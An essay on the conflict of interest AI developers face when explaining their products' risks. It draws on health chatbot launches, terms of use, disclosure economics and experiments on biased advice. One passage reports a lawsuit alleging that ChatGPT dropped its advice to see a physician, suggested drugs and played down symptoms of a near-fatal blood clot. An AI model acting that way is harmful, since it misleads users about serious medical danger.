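# Conflicts of Interest When AI Developers Educate Users About Risk

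## Why AI developers are asked to explain the risks of their own products

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems, usually called developers, also provide most of the public information about what can go wrong with those systems. They write the notices beneath the chat box, the terms of use, the technical reports that accompany a new model, and some of the free courses on using AI. Developers know more than anyone else about how their systems fail, but they earn money when people use those systems, so they have a conflict of interest whenever they explain the risks.

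Microsoft's consumer chatbot, Copilot, is an example. In March 2026, *Introducing Copilot Health* (Gross, Hames and colleagues, 2026) announced a separate space within Copilot where people could combine medical records, lab results and wearable data, and receive "personalized health insights that you can act on". The announcement said that Microsoft's consumer products already answered more than 50 million health questions a day. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, told Axios that health was "the most important application of AI, full stop" and described Microsoft as "a trusted brand" (*Microsoft previews Copilot Health AI tool*, 2026).

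Microsoft's terms of use for Copilot at that time, in effect since the previous October, included the sentence "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice" (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft described Copilot as "for entertainment purposes only", gave no warranty of any kind, and required users to cover its losses and legal fees if their use of Copilot led to a claim. After people online noticed the entertainment clause, the company confirmed that the clause needed updating, according to ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms*.

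Microsoft's launch announcement for Copilot Health ended with a caution that the feature does not replace professional medical advice. By August 2026 Microsoft was offering it in preview to paying Microsoft 365 subscribers. On a help page, *About Copilot Health*, the company invited them to ask what their symptoms might mean and what their lab results show, and put much the same caution just below.

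These messages are technically consistent. Microsoft presents the chatbot as able to help someone prepare for a doctor's appointment but not reliable enough to replace the doctor. But neither message does much to help someone with a worrying blood test result decide how far to trust a particular answer.

Other developers also pair promotion with caution. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) promised "support that people can trust", and heise online's *OpenAI promotes ChatGPT as a health assistant* described promotional stories in which users analyse their health data with the chatbot or have it check clothing for harmful substances. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users accept that they rely on the output at their "sole risk" and agree not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. Such disclaimers predate the health products. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we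 rely on information sharing?* (2023) compared the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI and found that all five disclaimed any warranty of quality, reliability or accuracy.

### What a conflict of interest is

The political theorist Dennis Thompson gave the standard account of conflicts of interest in a 1993 *New England Journal of Medicine* article on financial conflicts. He distinguished a primary interest, which a professional has a duty to serve, from secondary interests such as income or reputation. A doctor's primary interest is the patient's health, and a researcher's is the validity of the research. A conflict of interest is a set of conditions in which a secondary interest tends to unduly influence judgement about the primary one.

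Secondary interests are usually legitimate and often necessary, because doctors have to earn a living and a developer without revenue cannot fix its product. The definition also doesn't depend on motive. Outsiders can rarely tell whether money influenced a decision, and the person who made it may not know either, so conflict-of-interest rules address the situation rather than the motive. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties to a case steps aside, and this isn't treated as an admission of bribery. Similarly, a developer that explains the risks of its own product has a conflict of interest even if the explanation is entirely honest. The conflict isn't evidence that the explanation is false, but it is a reason to look for a check on it.

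In risk education, the primary interest is the user's accurate understanding of the danger. The secondary interests include subscriptions, the share price, protection against lawsuits and, increasingly, advertising. In April 2026, OpenAI stopped categorically blocking ads near medical, legal and financial advice, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. The marketing-data firm SE Ranking then found ads on 28.69% of the commercial health prompts it tried in ChatGPT. A company that earns money from such ads gains when people ask it more health questions, and would lose money if a warning sent some of them elsewhere.

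Thompson's account fits doctors better than advertisers, because a doctor has a professional duty to put the patient first, whereas everybody knows that a seller is selling. That difference matters less when a developer takes on the role of teacher. Microsoft (2026) wrote that it continues "to educate users on the limitations of AI" in its transparency note for Copilot, a public description of how the system works and where it falls short. Users who accept that offer are trusting the company in a way they would not trust an advertisement.

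### Why the task falls to developers

One reason developers are asked to explain the risks of their own products is that they hold the evidence. OpenAI reported, from its own analysis of conversations, that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. Over two years, more than 260 physicians gave it feedback on its model's answers over 600,000 times. It also scored its models on HealthBench, a test that grades answers against criteria written by physicians. No health ministry or university has a comparable record of what people ask a chatbot and how it replies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the details of how developers build, test and safeguard their systems remain largely hidden from users, insurers, investors and policymakers. They added that some of those details are legitimately confidential, so even a very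 open company would know more about its systems than outsiders do.

Developers also control the interface. A public agency can print a leaflet about medical chatbots, but only the developer can put a warning beside the chatbot's answer as someone reads it.

Developers also face legal pressure to explain risks. Under product liability law, a manufacturer must warn users of dangers that it knows about, or ought to know about, and that users would not find obvious. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and lawyers whose Restatements summarise the common law, stated in 1998 that a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable risk and their absence leaves the product not reasonably safe. The manufacturer can learn about a hazard more easily than individual buyers can, and buyers who know of it can take care or decide not to buy. How far the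 rule covers chatbots is still unsettled in the United States, although in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, which runs a chatbot app. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software as a product. California and the EU have also begun to require the largest developers to publish safety documents.

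A warning protects the company as well as the user. If a buyer ignores an adequate warning, the manufacturer can argue that it did its duty and the buyer chose the risk. The Institute's 1965 Restatement went further and let a seller assume that people would read and heed a warning. The 1998 version dropped that assumption and treated warnings as no substitute for a reasonably safe design, but companies still have an incentive to put a warning on record.

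Lawyers saw this incentive in OpenAI's revision of its usage policies in late 2025. The company barred the use of its services for tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional took part. In Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, Brenda Leong, a lawyer at the firm ZwillGen, said the aim was to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. An alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, also described the revisions as an attempt to limit liability, and noted that people could still ask the model legal and medical questions. OpenAI said that it had not changed how the model behaves, and that ChatGPT had never been a substitute for professional advice.

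A company preparing for lawsuits wants a warning broad enough to cover any harm that might occur. "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice" covers nearly all of them, but users need to know specifically which kinds of questions the system gets wrong, how often, and what a wrong answer looks like.

### The channels and their audiences

Developers inform users through at least six channels, including documents such as model cards, system cards and safety frameworks. A model card describes a model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is a longer report, usually published at release, on the risks, tests and safeguards of a model and the product around it. A safety framework is a standing policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

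| Channel | Typical content | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising and product names | What the system is good for, and the role it should play in the buyer's life | The general public, including people who have never used it |
| In-product notices | Disclaimers, meaning short standing notices that the system may be wrong | Users, during use |
| Terms of use | Forbidden uses, refusal of warranties, limits on liability | Every user formally; in practice lawyers and courts |
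| Model cards, system cards, safety frameworks and other reports | Test results, known failures, safeguards | Researchers, regulators, journalists, business customers |
| Courses and help pages | How to use the product and check its output | Teachers, employees, users who seek them out |
| Executives' statements | Forecasts of benefit and danger | News readers, investors, legislators |

Developers tend to give the most detailed information to the smallest audience. *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users?* (Cleaveland and Newman, 2023) describes an early case. OpenAI released a 60-page system card with GPT-4 and conceded in it that the model's safeguards were "limited and remain brittle in some cases". People who opened ChatGPT saw a welcome screen with only three short limitations. It said that the system might "occasionally" produce incorrect information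 or harmful or biased content, and that it knew little of the world after 2021. Cleaveland and Newman gave OpenAI credit for the card but doubted that it was useful to the average user. The screen and the model are long out of date, but developers still write long documents for specialists and a line or two for everyone else.

### Four tests of risk communication

Whether a developer has educated users depends on whether its information is true and complete, whether it reaches them and changes what they do, and whether outsiders can check it.

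Truth is the easiest standard to meet, because a vague statement, such as that Copilot can make mistakes, is hard to get wrong. Claims about how well a system performs deserve more care, since the developer chooses what performance means. Microsoft's Copilot note sets aside accuracy, the usual measure, and defines performance broadly to mean "that the application performs as users expect". A company could truthfully report excellent results under that definition if its users expected confident wrong answers and received them.

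A true statement can omit important information. Completeness here means that the developer tells users whatever it knows that would change a sensible user's decision, which doesn't require publishing everything. Outsiders have trouble judging whether a developer has done even this. According to Brundage and colleagues, public information rarely shows the exact conditions under which a developer ran a test, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

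A message about risk has to reach users and then change what they do, and companies easily confuse the two. A health chatbot's message would succeed if someone with a dangerous symptom went to hospital, or if someone who got a doubtful answer checked it elsewhere. Counting how many people saw the message measures only whether it reached them. The developer is again best placed to find out whether it changed what they did, because it has the usage logs.

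Being able to check a claim independently matters most when the speaker has a conflict of interest, because people can then believe the claim without having to trust the speaker. Anyone can check a claim about how well a chatbot handles lab reports by giving it a hundred of them and having a doctor mark the answers. But when Microsoft's note describes how red teams, people who deliberately try to make a system fail, probed Copilot before release, readers cannot learn everything the teams found. Brundage and colleagues argued that outsiders are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that approach has worked in other industries, and that publishing more documents cannot solve the problem alone. They proposed that independent experts with access to confidential material verify companies' claims.

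### The case for developer-led education

The best argument for leaving the job with developers is that only they can shape a chatbot's replies. When someone describes chest pain to a chatbot at two in the morning, the only risk communication that can help is in the reply. OpenAI reported that its physicians had influenced how urgently the model encourages people to see a clinician. No regulator or charity could deliver this kind of safety education, and it reaches people who would never open a system card.

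Another reason to ask developers is that they can update warnings quickly. They change their models and products constantly, and they can change a notice for every user on the same day. Independent reviewers work more slowly, so their guide to a chatbot's weaknesses could describe a version that nobody uses any more. Brundage and colleagues, who want far more outside auditing, acknowledged that an audit's conclusion may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Because developers also know more about their products, it is hard to design any system of risk education without them.

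Knowledge, reach and speed enable a developer to inform people about risks, but give it no particular reason to do so when the information would hurt sales. The argument that it has such a reason rests mainly on legal liability and partly on reputation. A company that hides a known danger can face claims for failure to warn, and false advertising is unlawful whether or not anyone is hurt. A newspaper columnist who plays down the same danger usually risks little. On this view, the developer is the most credible speaker because it has the most to lose from a false statement.

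A developer's potential losses depend partly on contracts it wrote. OpenAI's terms limit its total liability to $100 or the amount a customer paid over the previous twelve months, whichever is greater, and send most disputes to individual arbitration, though only as far as the law allows. One lawsuit may show how far courts will enforce such clauses. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports that the plaintiff alleges ChatGPT at first advised seeing a physician, but in later conversations dropped the advice, suggested specific drugs and played down the symptoms of a near-fatal blood clot in the lung. If the allegations are true, the user received the standard warning, but ChatGPT later persuaded the user to disregard it.

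## Economic theory: when an interested seller's disclosure can be believed

Economists have studied the same problem in other markets for half a century, mostly using used cars, diamonds and boxes of fruit as examples. In 1970 George Akerlof explained why a buyer's ignorance hurts honest sellers too. If buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, every car sells for the same price, and owners of good cars keep them rather than accept that price. Sellers of good products therefore want a way to prove their quality. In later models, whether a seller with something to gain can supply that proof depends mainly on what buyers can check.

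### Why silence can give a bad product away

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller of boxes that could each hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and must not lie, but may say as little as he likes. If he announces that a box holds at least six apples, buyers should conclude that it holds exactly six, because if it held seven, he would have said so and charged more. If he says nothing, they should conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the true number. Grossman found that this holds even for a monopolist whom buyers will never meet again.

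Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hide facts but cannot misreport them. The buyers in his model adopt "extreme skepticism" and assume that the salesman withholds information only when it is very unfavourable. Economists call this process unravelling.

The same reasoning applies to failure rates. Suppose that an AI system fails at some task 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5% of the time, that each rate is equally likely, and that buyers know the developer has measured it. If every developer kept quiet, buyers would assume the average, 3%. Developers at 1% and 2% would then gain by publishing their figures. Buyers would now assume that a silent developer's rate was 4%, the average of the remaining three, so the developer at 3% would publish too. The last two average 4.5%, so the developer at 4% would also publish. Only the developer at 5% would have no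 reason to publish, and buyers could infer its rate from its silence. This happens without a law requiring disclosure, as long as developers cannot lie about their rates.

### What the result assumes

Unravelling depends on several conditions, and AI products meet some of them better than others.

| Assumption | How well it fits AI products |
|---|---|
| The seller cannot lie, and buyers can check its claims cheaply | Outsiders can rerun a public benchmark, but not an internal test on private data |
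| The seller knows the quality, and buyers know that it does | Developers run many tests, but outsiders seldom know which ones |
| Disclosure costs the seller nothing | A detailed account of weaknesses may help attackers, rivals and people who sue |
| Buyers can take in everything the seller reports | A system card may run to dozens of pages, and most users see a line or two |
| All buyers agree on which product is better | A programmer and a patient care about different failures |
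| Buyers know which risks to ask about | Someone who has never heard of hallucinations, false content that a system presents as fact, won't notice that the figure is missing |
| Buyers assume the worst about silence | Doubtful, and a matter for experiments rather than theory |

Even a modest cost of disclosure stops the process early. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, sets out models in which disclosure is costly to a firm, either because the information must be verified or because competitors learn from it. In the example above, publishing improves buyers' estimate of the developer at 4% by only half a percentage point. If publishing costs slightly more than that improvement is worth, the developer stays silent, as does the developer at 5%.

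Milgrom also considered a salesman with many facts and a buyer who can absorb only a few of them. The salesman reports the most favourable facts, up to the buyer's limit, so a rational buyer assumes that every unreported fact is no better than the worst one reported. A developer that runs fifty tests and puts five benchmark scores on its launch page fits this model well, though a buyer could correct for the selection only by knowing roughly how many tests were run.

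Sellers also face less pressure to disclose when their products have many features. Hotz and Xiao showed that a firm with a good product may keep quiet about its quality even when disclosure is free. Better-informed customers may compare competing products more closely, which forces prices down for all sellers. A developer with an excellent record on medical questions could therefore prefer that nobody compare such records.

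The awareness condition matters especially for new technologies. *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* (Li, Peitz and Zhao, 2014) models a firm with some customers who know that its product might have a harmful effect and others who have never thought of it. The more customers are unaware, the less likely the firm is to disclose, because disclosure would alert people who would otherwise buy without worrying. The firm discloses more when it can aim the information at customers who already know about the risk. AI developers do something similar when they give specialists a long system card and ordinary users a short notice, although they may have other reasons, such as the cards' technical content.

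### When the developer may have nothing to report

Buyers can conclude that a silent seller is hiding bad news only if they know the seller has information to disclose. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold news whose release would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell a manager with bad news from a manager with no news, and a manager with no news has no way to prove it.

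Take the same five failure rates, but suppose there is only a 60% chance that a developer has measured its own. If all developers are silent, buyers again assume 3%, and those with evidence of 1% or 2% publish. The silent group then consists of developers without evidence, who make up 40% of all developers and average 3%, and those who know their rate is 3, 4 or 5%, who make up 12% each. Their average is 3.47%, so the developer at 3% publishes as well. That leaves the following group:

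| Silent developers | Share of all developers | Failure rate | Share × rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.40 | 3% on average | 1.20 |
| Evidence of 4% | 0.12 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Evidence of 5% | 0.12 | 5% | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.64 | | 2.28 |

Dividing 2.28 by 0.64 gives 3.56%, the figure buyers should assume for a product whose developer has published nothing. The developer at 4% would look worse if it published, so the process stops there.

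Buyers in this example know exactly how often developers hide bad results, and their estimate is right on average. But they estimate the same 3.56% failure rate for the product that fails 5% of the time and for the untested products, which average 3%. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, described firms with bad news as riding on the coattails of firms that don't know their own risks.

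Disclosure depends heavily on how likely buyers think it is that the developer has evidence. If they put the chance above five in six, the developer whose product fails 4% of the time publishes, and only the worst one hides its results. If they put it at 90%, they assume that a product whose developer publishes nothing fails 4.29% of the time. Anything that shows which tests a developer has run, even a list without results, therefore puts pressure on it to publish the results. Buyers might reasonably assume that a large developer has some evidence, since a company that answers millions of health questions a day has surely looked at how well it answers them. They have less reason to assume that it has measured any particular failure, such as how often its chatbot misses a dangerous combination of drugs.

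### Claims that nobody can check

Much of what companies tell users about risk can't be verified, even in principle. Grossman's example was a doctor who announces, "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world." Nobody can test this, because "best" has no definite meaning. Economists call messages that are free to send and impossible to check "cheap talk." The standard analysis, *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), shows that an informed sender whose interests differ from the listener's will report only a range in which the truth lies. It also shows that, under further assumptions, the messages can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

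An example shows why a developer can't credibly report an exact figure. Suppose a system's failure rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10%, and users choose how carefully to check its answers based on what they believe the rate is. The developer wants them to take some care, because injured customers leave or sue. But it also wants them to use the product freely, so it would like them to act as though the rate were one percentage point lower than it is. If users took its figures at face value, a developer whose system fails 7% of the time would report 6%. Users would learn to add a point, the developer would then subtract two, and soon users could learn nothing from the reported figures.

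Two broad messages can still be honest. Let "low risk" mean anything up to 7% and "high risk" anything above it. Users who hear "low risk" assume 3.5%, the middle of that range, and users who hear "high risk" assume 8.5%. A developer whose risk is exactly 7% wants users to act on 6%, which is equally far from both figures, so it has no preference between the messages. Every developer below 7% prefers "low risk" and every developer above it prefers "high risk", so none of them gains by lying.

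The developer can send fewer credible messages as its interests diverge from users' interests. If it wanted users to underestimate the rate by only half a point, three messages could be credible. At two and a half points, users should ignore everything it tells them. The ranges are also unequal, with "low risk" covering seven points and "high risk" only three, so a reassuring message from an interested seller is less precise than an alarming one.

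A promise of support "that people can trust" is cheap talk in this sense, and so is a standing notice that a chatbot can make mistakes. The developer would display the same notice whether the system failed once in twenty answers or once in two thousand, so users can't infer from it how often the system fails. Users who had never considered that the system is sometimes wrong can still learn this the first time they see the notice, but it doesn't help them decide which answers to check.

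### Choosing the test

A developer can also design a test to produce favourable results, then publish results that are true and verifiable. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, analysed this using the example of a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate and must report all the findings. The judge knows that the prosecutor wants a conviction, initially believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By choosing the investigation to maximise convictions, the prosecutor obtains them in 60% of cases.

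An AI developer that chooses how its systems are tested can increase adoption without making any false statements. Suppose that 30 of every 100 new systems are safe for some use, that nobody knows which, and that users adopt a system if they think it at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test, users adopt none of them. With a perfect test, only the 30 safe systems pass, and users adopt those. The developer does better with a lenient test that passes all 30 safe systems and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. Half of the 60 systems that pass are safe, which just meets the users' threshold, so they adopt all 60, twice as many as with the perfect test.

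Users gain nothing from the lenient test. If they rejected every system without testing, they would choose correctly 70 times out of 100. With the lenient test, they correctly reject 40 systems and correctly adopt 30, which is also 70 correct choices. The perfect test would let them choose correctly every time. In the model, users' best protection is to require more confidence before adopting a system. If they required 80% confidence, the developer could let through only seven or eight of the 70 unsafe systems, and adoption would fall to 37.5%.

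The result assumes that users know how the test works and that the developer cannot hide an unwelcome finding. Kamenica and Gentzkow argued that this is realistic where a law or public register fixes the design in advance, as medical journals require for clinical trials, or where hiding the findings afterwards would be damaging. Their example was tobacco companies, which could commission outside studies on smoking and limit how precise those studies were. They also showed that letting the developer hide findings does not change the outcome, provided that users know which test it ran and can verify whatever it reveals.

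AI developers often have more freedom than the prosecutor in the model, because they can choose the questions, the pass mark and the number of attempts per question without readers of the published score necessarily knowing any of these. A reader who mistakes a lenient test for a strict one can become more confident than the evidence justifies, which cannot happen to the judge.

DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, studied sellers who both choose the test and decide whether to reveal the result. They found that simple pass-or-fail certificates are likely to dominate such a market, and that a planner could make the market more informative by raising the certification standard. Readers therefore learn little from a developer's statement that a model "passed" its safety tests until they know how often a dangerous model would have passed.

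### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Requiring developers to publish whatever they find would address selective silence, but they may then investigate less. Polinsky and Shavell compared firms that must disclose what they know about their products' risks with firms that may choose whether to, and found that a test is worth more to a firm that can hide the result.

In the failure-rate example, suppose that a developer loses $1 million in revenue for each percentage point that buyers add to their estimate of its product's failure rate. Under voluntary disclosure, buyers estimate a rate of 3.56% for an untested product. A developer that tests can publish a rate of 1, 2 or 3% and withhold a rate of 4 or 5%, so buyers' estimate for its product averages about 2.62%. The test is therefore worth about $940,000 to the developer. Roughly $560,000 of that comes from avoiding buyers' suspicion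 of products with no published rate, and the rest comes from hiding bad results.

Now suppose the law requires developers to publish whatever they know. Only developers that haven't tested their product can stay silent, so buyers don't take silence as a sign of bad results, and they estimate the product's failure rate at 3%. Tested products also have an average failure rate of 3%, since developers must publish bad results along with good ones. On these simple assumptions, testing is worth nothing to a developer, so the developer won't pay for it. In Polinsky and Shavell's fuller model, a firm can also use the result to set a better price, so testing keeps some value, but less than under voluntary disclosure.

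In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can leave society better off, and they could find no simple rule for telling which. A duty to disclose gives buyers the bad news as well as the good, and stops them from overestimating the danger of untested products. The freedom to stay silent leads to more testing, and so to more good news.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1984) show in *The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* that requiring firms to disclose test results can produce less information than leaving disclosure voluntary, even when testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers who know the test is free won't believe that a silent firm doesn't know the result, so firms test and disclose what they find. When disclosure is compulsory, however, a firm may do better by not testing.

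Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, concluded that sellers should have to disclose what they know. In his model, sellers who are allowed to stay silent spend too much on acquiring information, because part of their reward is a better price rather than any benefit to society. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, pointed out that this result depends on sellers and buyers being equally ignorant before anyone investigates. When the seller already knows more, as an AI developer does, compulsory disclosure no longer produces the ideal outcome.

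*The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules* (Dahm, González and Porteiro, 2017) models a firm that risks a fine if a regulator catches it withholding results. Stricter enforcement reduces selective reporting but also the search for information, so the best policy may tolerate some concealment.

A regulator could require firms to run tests as well as disclose the results. Polinsky and Shavell accepted that a government able to control testing perfectly should make firms disclose everything, but doubted that regulators know enough to control testing that well. They noted that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds but not for a heavier one. This problem would be worse for AI, because the developer knows far more than the regulator about which tests might reveal something alarming.

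How much this matters for AI depends on why developers test. The models omit a strong motive, which is to fix faults before customers find them. If fewer hallucinations mean more subscribers, a developer will keep measuring hallucinations whatever the disclosure rules. Developers would probably be most reluctant to run tests whose results would frighten the public or help a plaintiff without showing how to improve the product, such as a study of how many users a chatbot has harmed.

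### What can restore credibility

Liability changes a developer's incentives most when it is strict, meaning that the developer pays for harm however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell found that under a negligence rule, firms take the required care and then owe nothing, so customers bear the losses and firms still gain by hiding bad news. Under strict liability, firms compensate customers and include the expected cost of accidents in the price. If users can also reduce the danger by taking precautions, the firm gains by telling them even unwelcome facts, because it pays for accidents that better-informed users would have avoided. This fits chatbots well, since users can often prevent harm by checking doubtful answers.

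Liability works only if the company pays. Contracts that cap damages at $100 weaken it to the extent courts enforce them, and so does the difficulty of proving that a chatbot's answer caused an injury. Full compensation would also leave users little reason to be careful, so Polinsky and Shavell would deny it to those who failed to take proper precautions. That rule would give companies another reason to issue broad disclaimers, since nearly every injured user will have ignored one and could be denied compensation.

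A warranty can partly substitute for proof of quality. Grossman showed that a seller who can't prove the quality of a car can still promise to pay if it breaks down, and that rational buyers will take anything less than a full warranty as a bad sign. The promise has to depend on an event that both sides can observe. Some AI failures meet that condition, but it is harder to establish that a chatbot gave bad advice, and the outcome depends partly on what the user asked and did. Those difficulties may explain why all five developers whose terms the Future of Life Institute compared disclaimed any warranty. When every seller does so, buyers can't use warranties to choose among them.

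Reputation gives a seller a reason to be honest if future customers are worth more than a quick gain from deceiving present ones. In the classic version of this theory, by Klein and Leffler, prices stay high enough above cost to make future sales worth protecting (summarised in Rasmusen 1989, *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs*). But repeat business may not be enough. In market experiments reported by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, the need for repeat customers did not lead sellers to build a reputation for good quality, but a requirement for truthful advertising or labelling did.

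Customers can punish a seller for a bad product only if they notice that it was bad. People usually ask a chatbot questions they can't answer themselves, so they may not notice a fluent mistake. Most users also never encounter the rare but serious failures. Developers replace their models often, which makes past experience a poor guide to the current version. Reputation should therefore discipline developers best on frequent, visible faults, such as code that doesn't run.

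Smith notes that managers publish bad news about earnings more often than models of voluntary disclosure can explain, and suggests that they may be protecting their reputation for candour or avoiding lawsuits. AI developers also disclose weaknesses in their products. For example, OpenAI conceded in GPT-4's system card that the model's safeguards were brittle.

Outside verification addresses the problem more directly. Stahl and Strausz (2017) argued that commercial testing agencies and rating firms exist because sellers cannot credibly convey quality on their own. A developer can have an independent body attest to its results, which makes otherwise unverifiable claims checkable, although the certificate's value depends on who appoints and pays the certifier.

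Competitors can also test each other's products. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, found that firms have an incentive to expose rivals' violations when this gets the rivals' products barred from sale. This works when there is a moderate number of rivals, all selling good products under well-known names, which describes the leading AI developers fairly well. But it requires a standard that a product can violate, and testing by a regulator can crowd it out. Better outside information can also leave the audience worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, showed that this can happen where disclosure is costly, because a better external source can lead the interested party to reveal less.

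A certifier can confirm that a model failed 3% of the time on a given test, but will struggle to confirm that the developer ran no other test with a worse result. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that private certifiers could not establish what a firm doesn't know. They thought a government might be able to, because it can compel testimony under oath and demand documents under threat of criminal penalties.

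## Laboratory experiments on biased advisers, silence and warnings

Economic theory predicts that people will discount what a self-interested speaker tells them and treat the speaker's silence as bad news. Participants in laboratory experiments usually do both, but not enough. In several experiments, people who learned of their adviser's conflict of interest did worse than people who didn't, because their advisers exaggerated more.

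Most of these experiments test disclosure of how the adviser earns money, rather than of a product's risks. Most AI users realise that a developer profits from its own chatbot, so they resemble the participants who know about the adviser's conflict of interest.

### Guessing the value of a jar of coins

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment, which assigned 147 Carnegie Mellon students to be either advisers or guessers. In each of six rounds, advisers closely examined a jar of coins, which they knew held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Guessers read the suggestion, then saw the jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away and made their own estimate.

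A guesser who came within 50 cents of the true value earned $5 for that round. The payment shrank as the error grew and reached zero for errors above $5. One group of advisers earned money on the same scale, so they wanted the guess to be accurate. The other advisers earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. In one of the two groups with this conflict, guessers saw a note about it in large type under the adviser's suggestion. Everyone received $7.50 plus the earnings from one round chosen at random.

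Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives these averages:

| | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Guesser's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Guesser's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Guesser's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
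| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers with a hidden conflict suggested values $3.32 above what they privately believed. When the guesser knew about the conflict, advisers inflated their suggestions by $7.10. Guessers who knew discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, which was not enough to offset the roughly $4 increase in exaggeration. These guessers earned 21% less than those who didn't know, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.052). The increases in the advisers' exaggeration and the guessers' errors were both significant.

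The jars were harder to judge than the researchers had intended, and most people undervalued them, so inflated advice sometimes pushed guesses towards the truth. When the conflict was disclosed, the average guess was within two cents of the true average of $18.16, although individual guesses were further off. To correct for the undervaluing, the researchers also scored guesses against what advisers without a conflict privately thought the jars were worth. Scored this way, guessers earned $2.42 without a conflict, $1.89 with a hidden one and $1.42 with a disclosed one.

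A second experiment, with 261 people, replaced the jars with four houses in Pittsburgh, whose prices participants could judge better. Each guesser kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers wrote out the disclosure by hand. Disclosing the conflict raised the average suggestion from about $236,000 to $255,000. Guessers discounted the advice by about $14,000 more, which again wasn't enough to offset the increase, and their earnings per house fell from $1.37 to $0.87.

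### Why the advice got worse

Cain and his co-authors proposed that advisers may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, or may feel that misleading a warned listener is acceptable, which the researchers called moral licensing. Later experiments supported moral licensing more clearly. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reported that people judged it less unethical to mislead someone if a disclosure came first. Many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more, but a smaller group exaggerated less because they expected guessers to reject anything too obviously inflated.

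Moral licensing could affect a developer too. Employees who know that their company has warned users, in its terms of use, not to rely on its chatbot for important advice may feel freer to advertise it as a health assistant. This is only an analogy, because the experiments tested individuals rather than companies.

People making a guess also find it hard to disregard a number they have seen, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Cain's dissertation describes an unpublished experiment in which 112 students saw figures that were 50% too high or too low before answering questions such as how many people live in the United States. Some read that the source of the figure wanted them to answer too high, others that it wanted them to answer too low, and others that the figure was random. A fourth group read a vague warning, modelled on those common in industry, that the source "may have been trying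 to get you to answer one way or another". A notice that a chatbot can make mistakes is at least as vague. The anchors strongly affected the answers, and the type of warning made no significant difference.

Expertise may not help much. *Biased Advice* (Robertson, 2010) describes an experiment in which doctors read research abstracts about a new drug, some of which declared a conflict of interest. The declaration had no significant effect on how likely the doctors were to prescribe the drug.

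### How well the result holds up

Robertson repeated the coin-jar task online and scored guesses against the unconflicted advisers' estimates. The average error was $3.56 with an unconflicted adviser, $4.85 with a hidden conflict and $6.49 with a disclosed one. This replicates only the half of the original finding that concerns guessers. Robertson took the advice from the averages in the 2005 experiment, so the results can't confirm that real advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. A group with no adviser had an average error of $11.65, so guessers did much better with a biased but knowledgeable adviser than with none.

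Sah and Loewenstein (2014) tested 97 pairs of advisers and guessers in *Nothing to Declare*. Advisers knew how many dots in a large grid were filled, while guessers saw only a corner of it. Guessers earned $5 for an answer within ten dots of the truth, and advisers earned $10 if the guesser's answer was at least 100 too high. Advice averaged 29 dots too high when the conflict was hidden and 92 when it was disclosed. Guessers who knew about the conflict reported less trust in the advice, but their answers averaged 100 dots too high, slightly worse than the advice itself.

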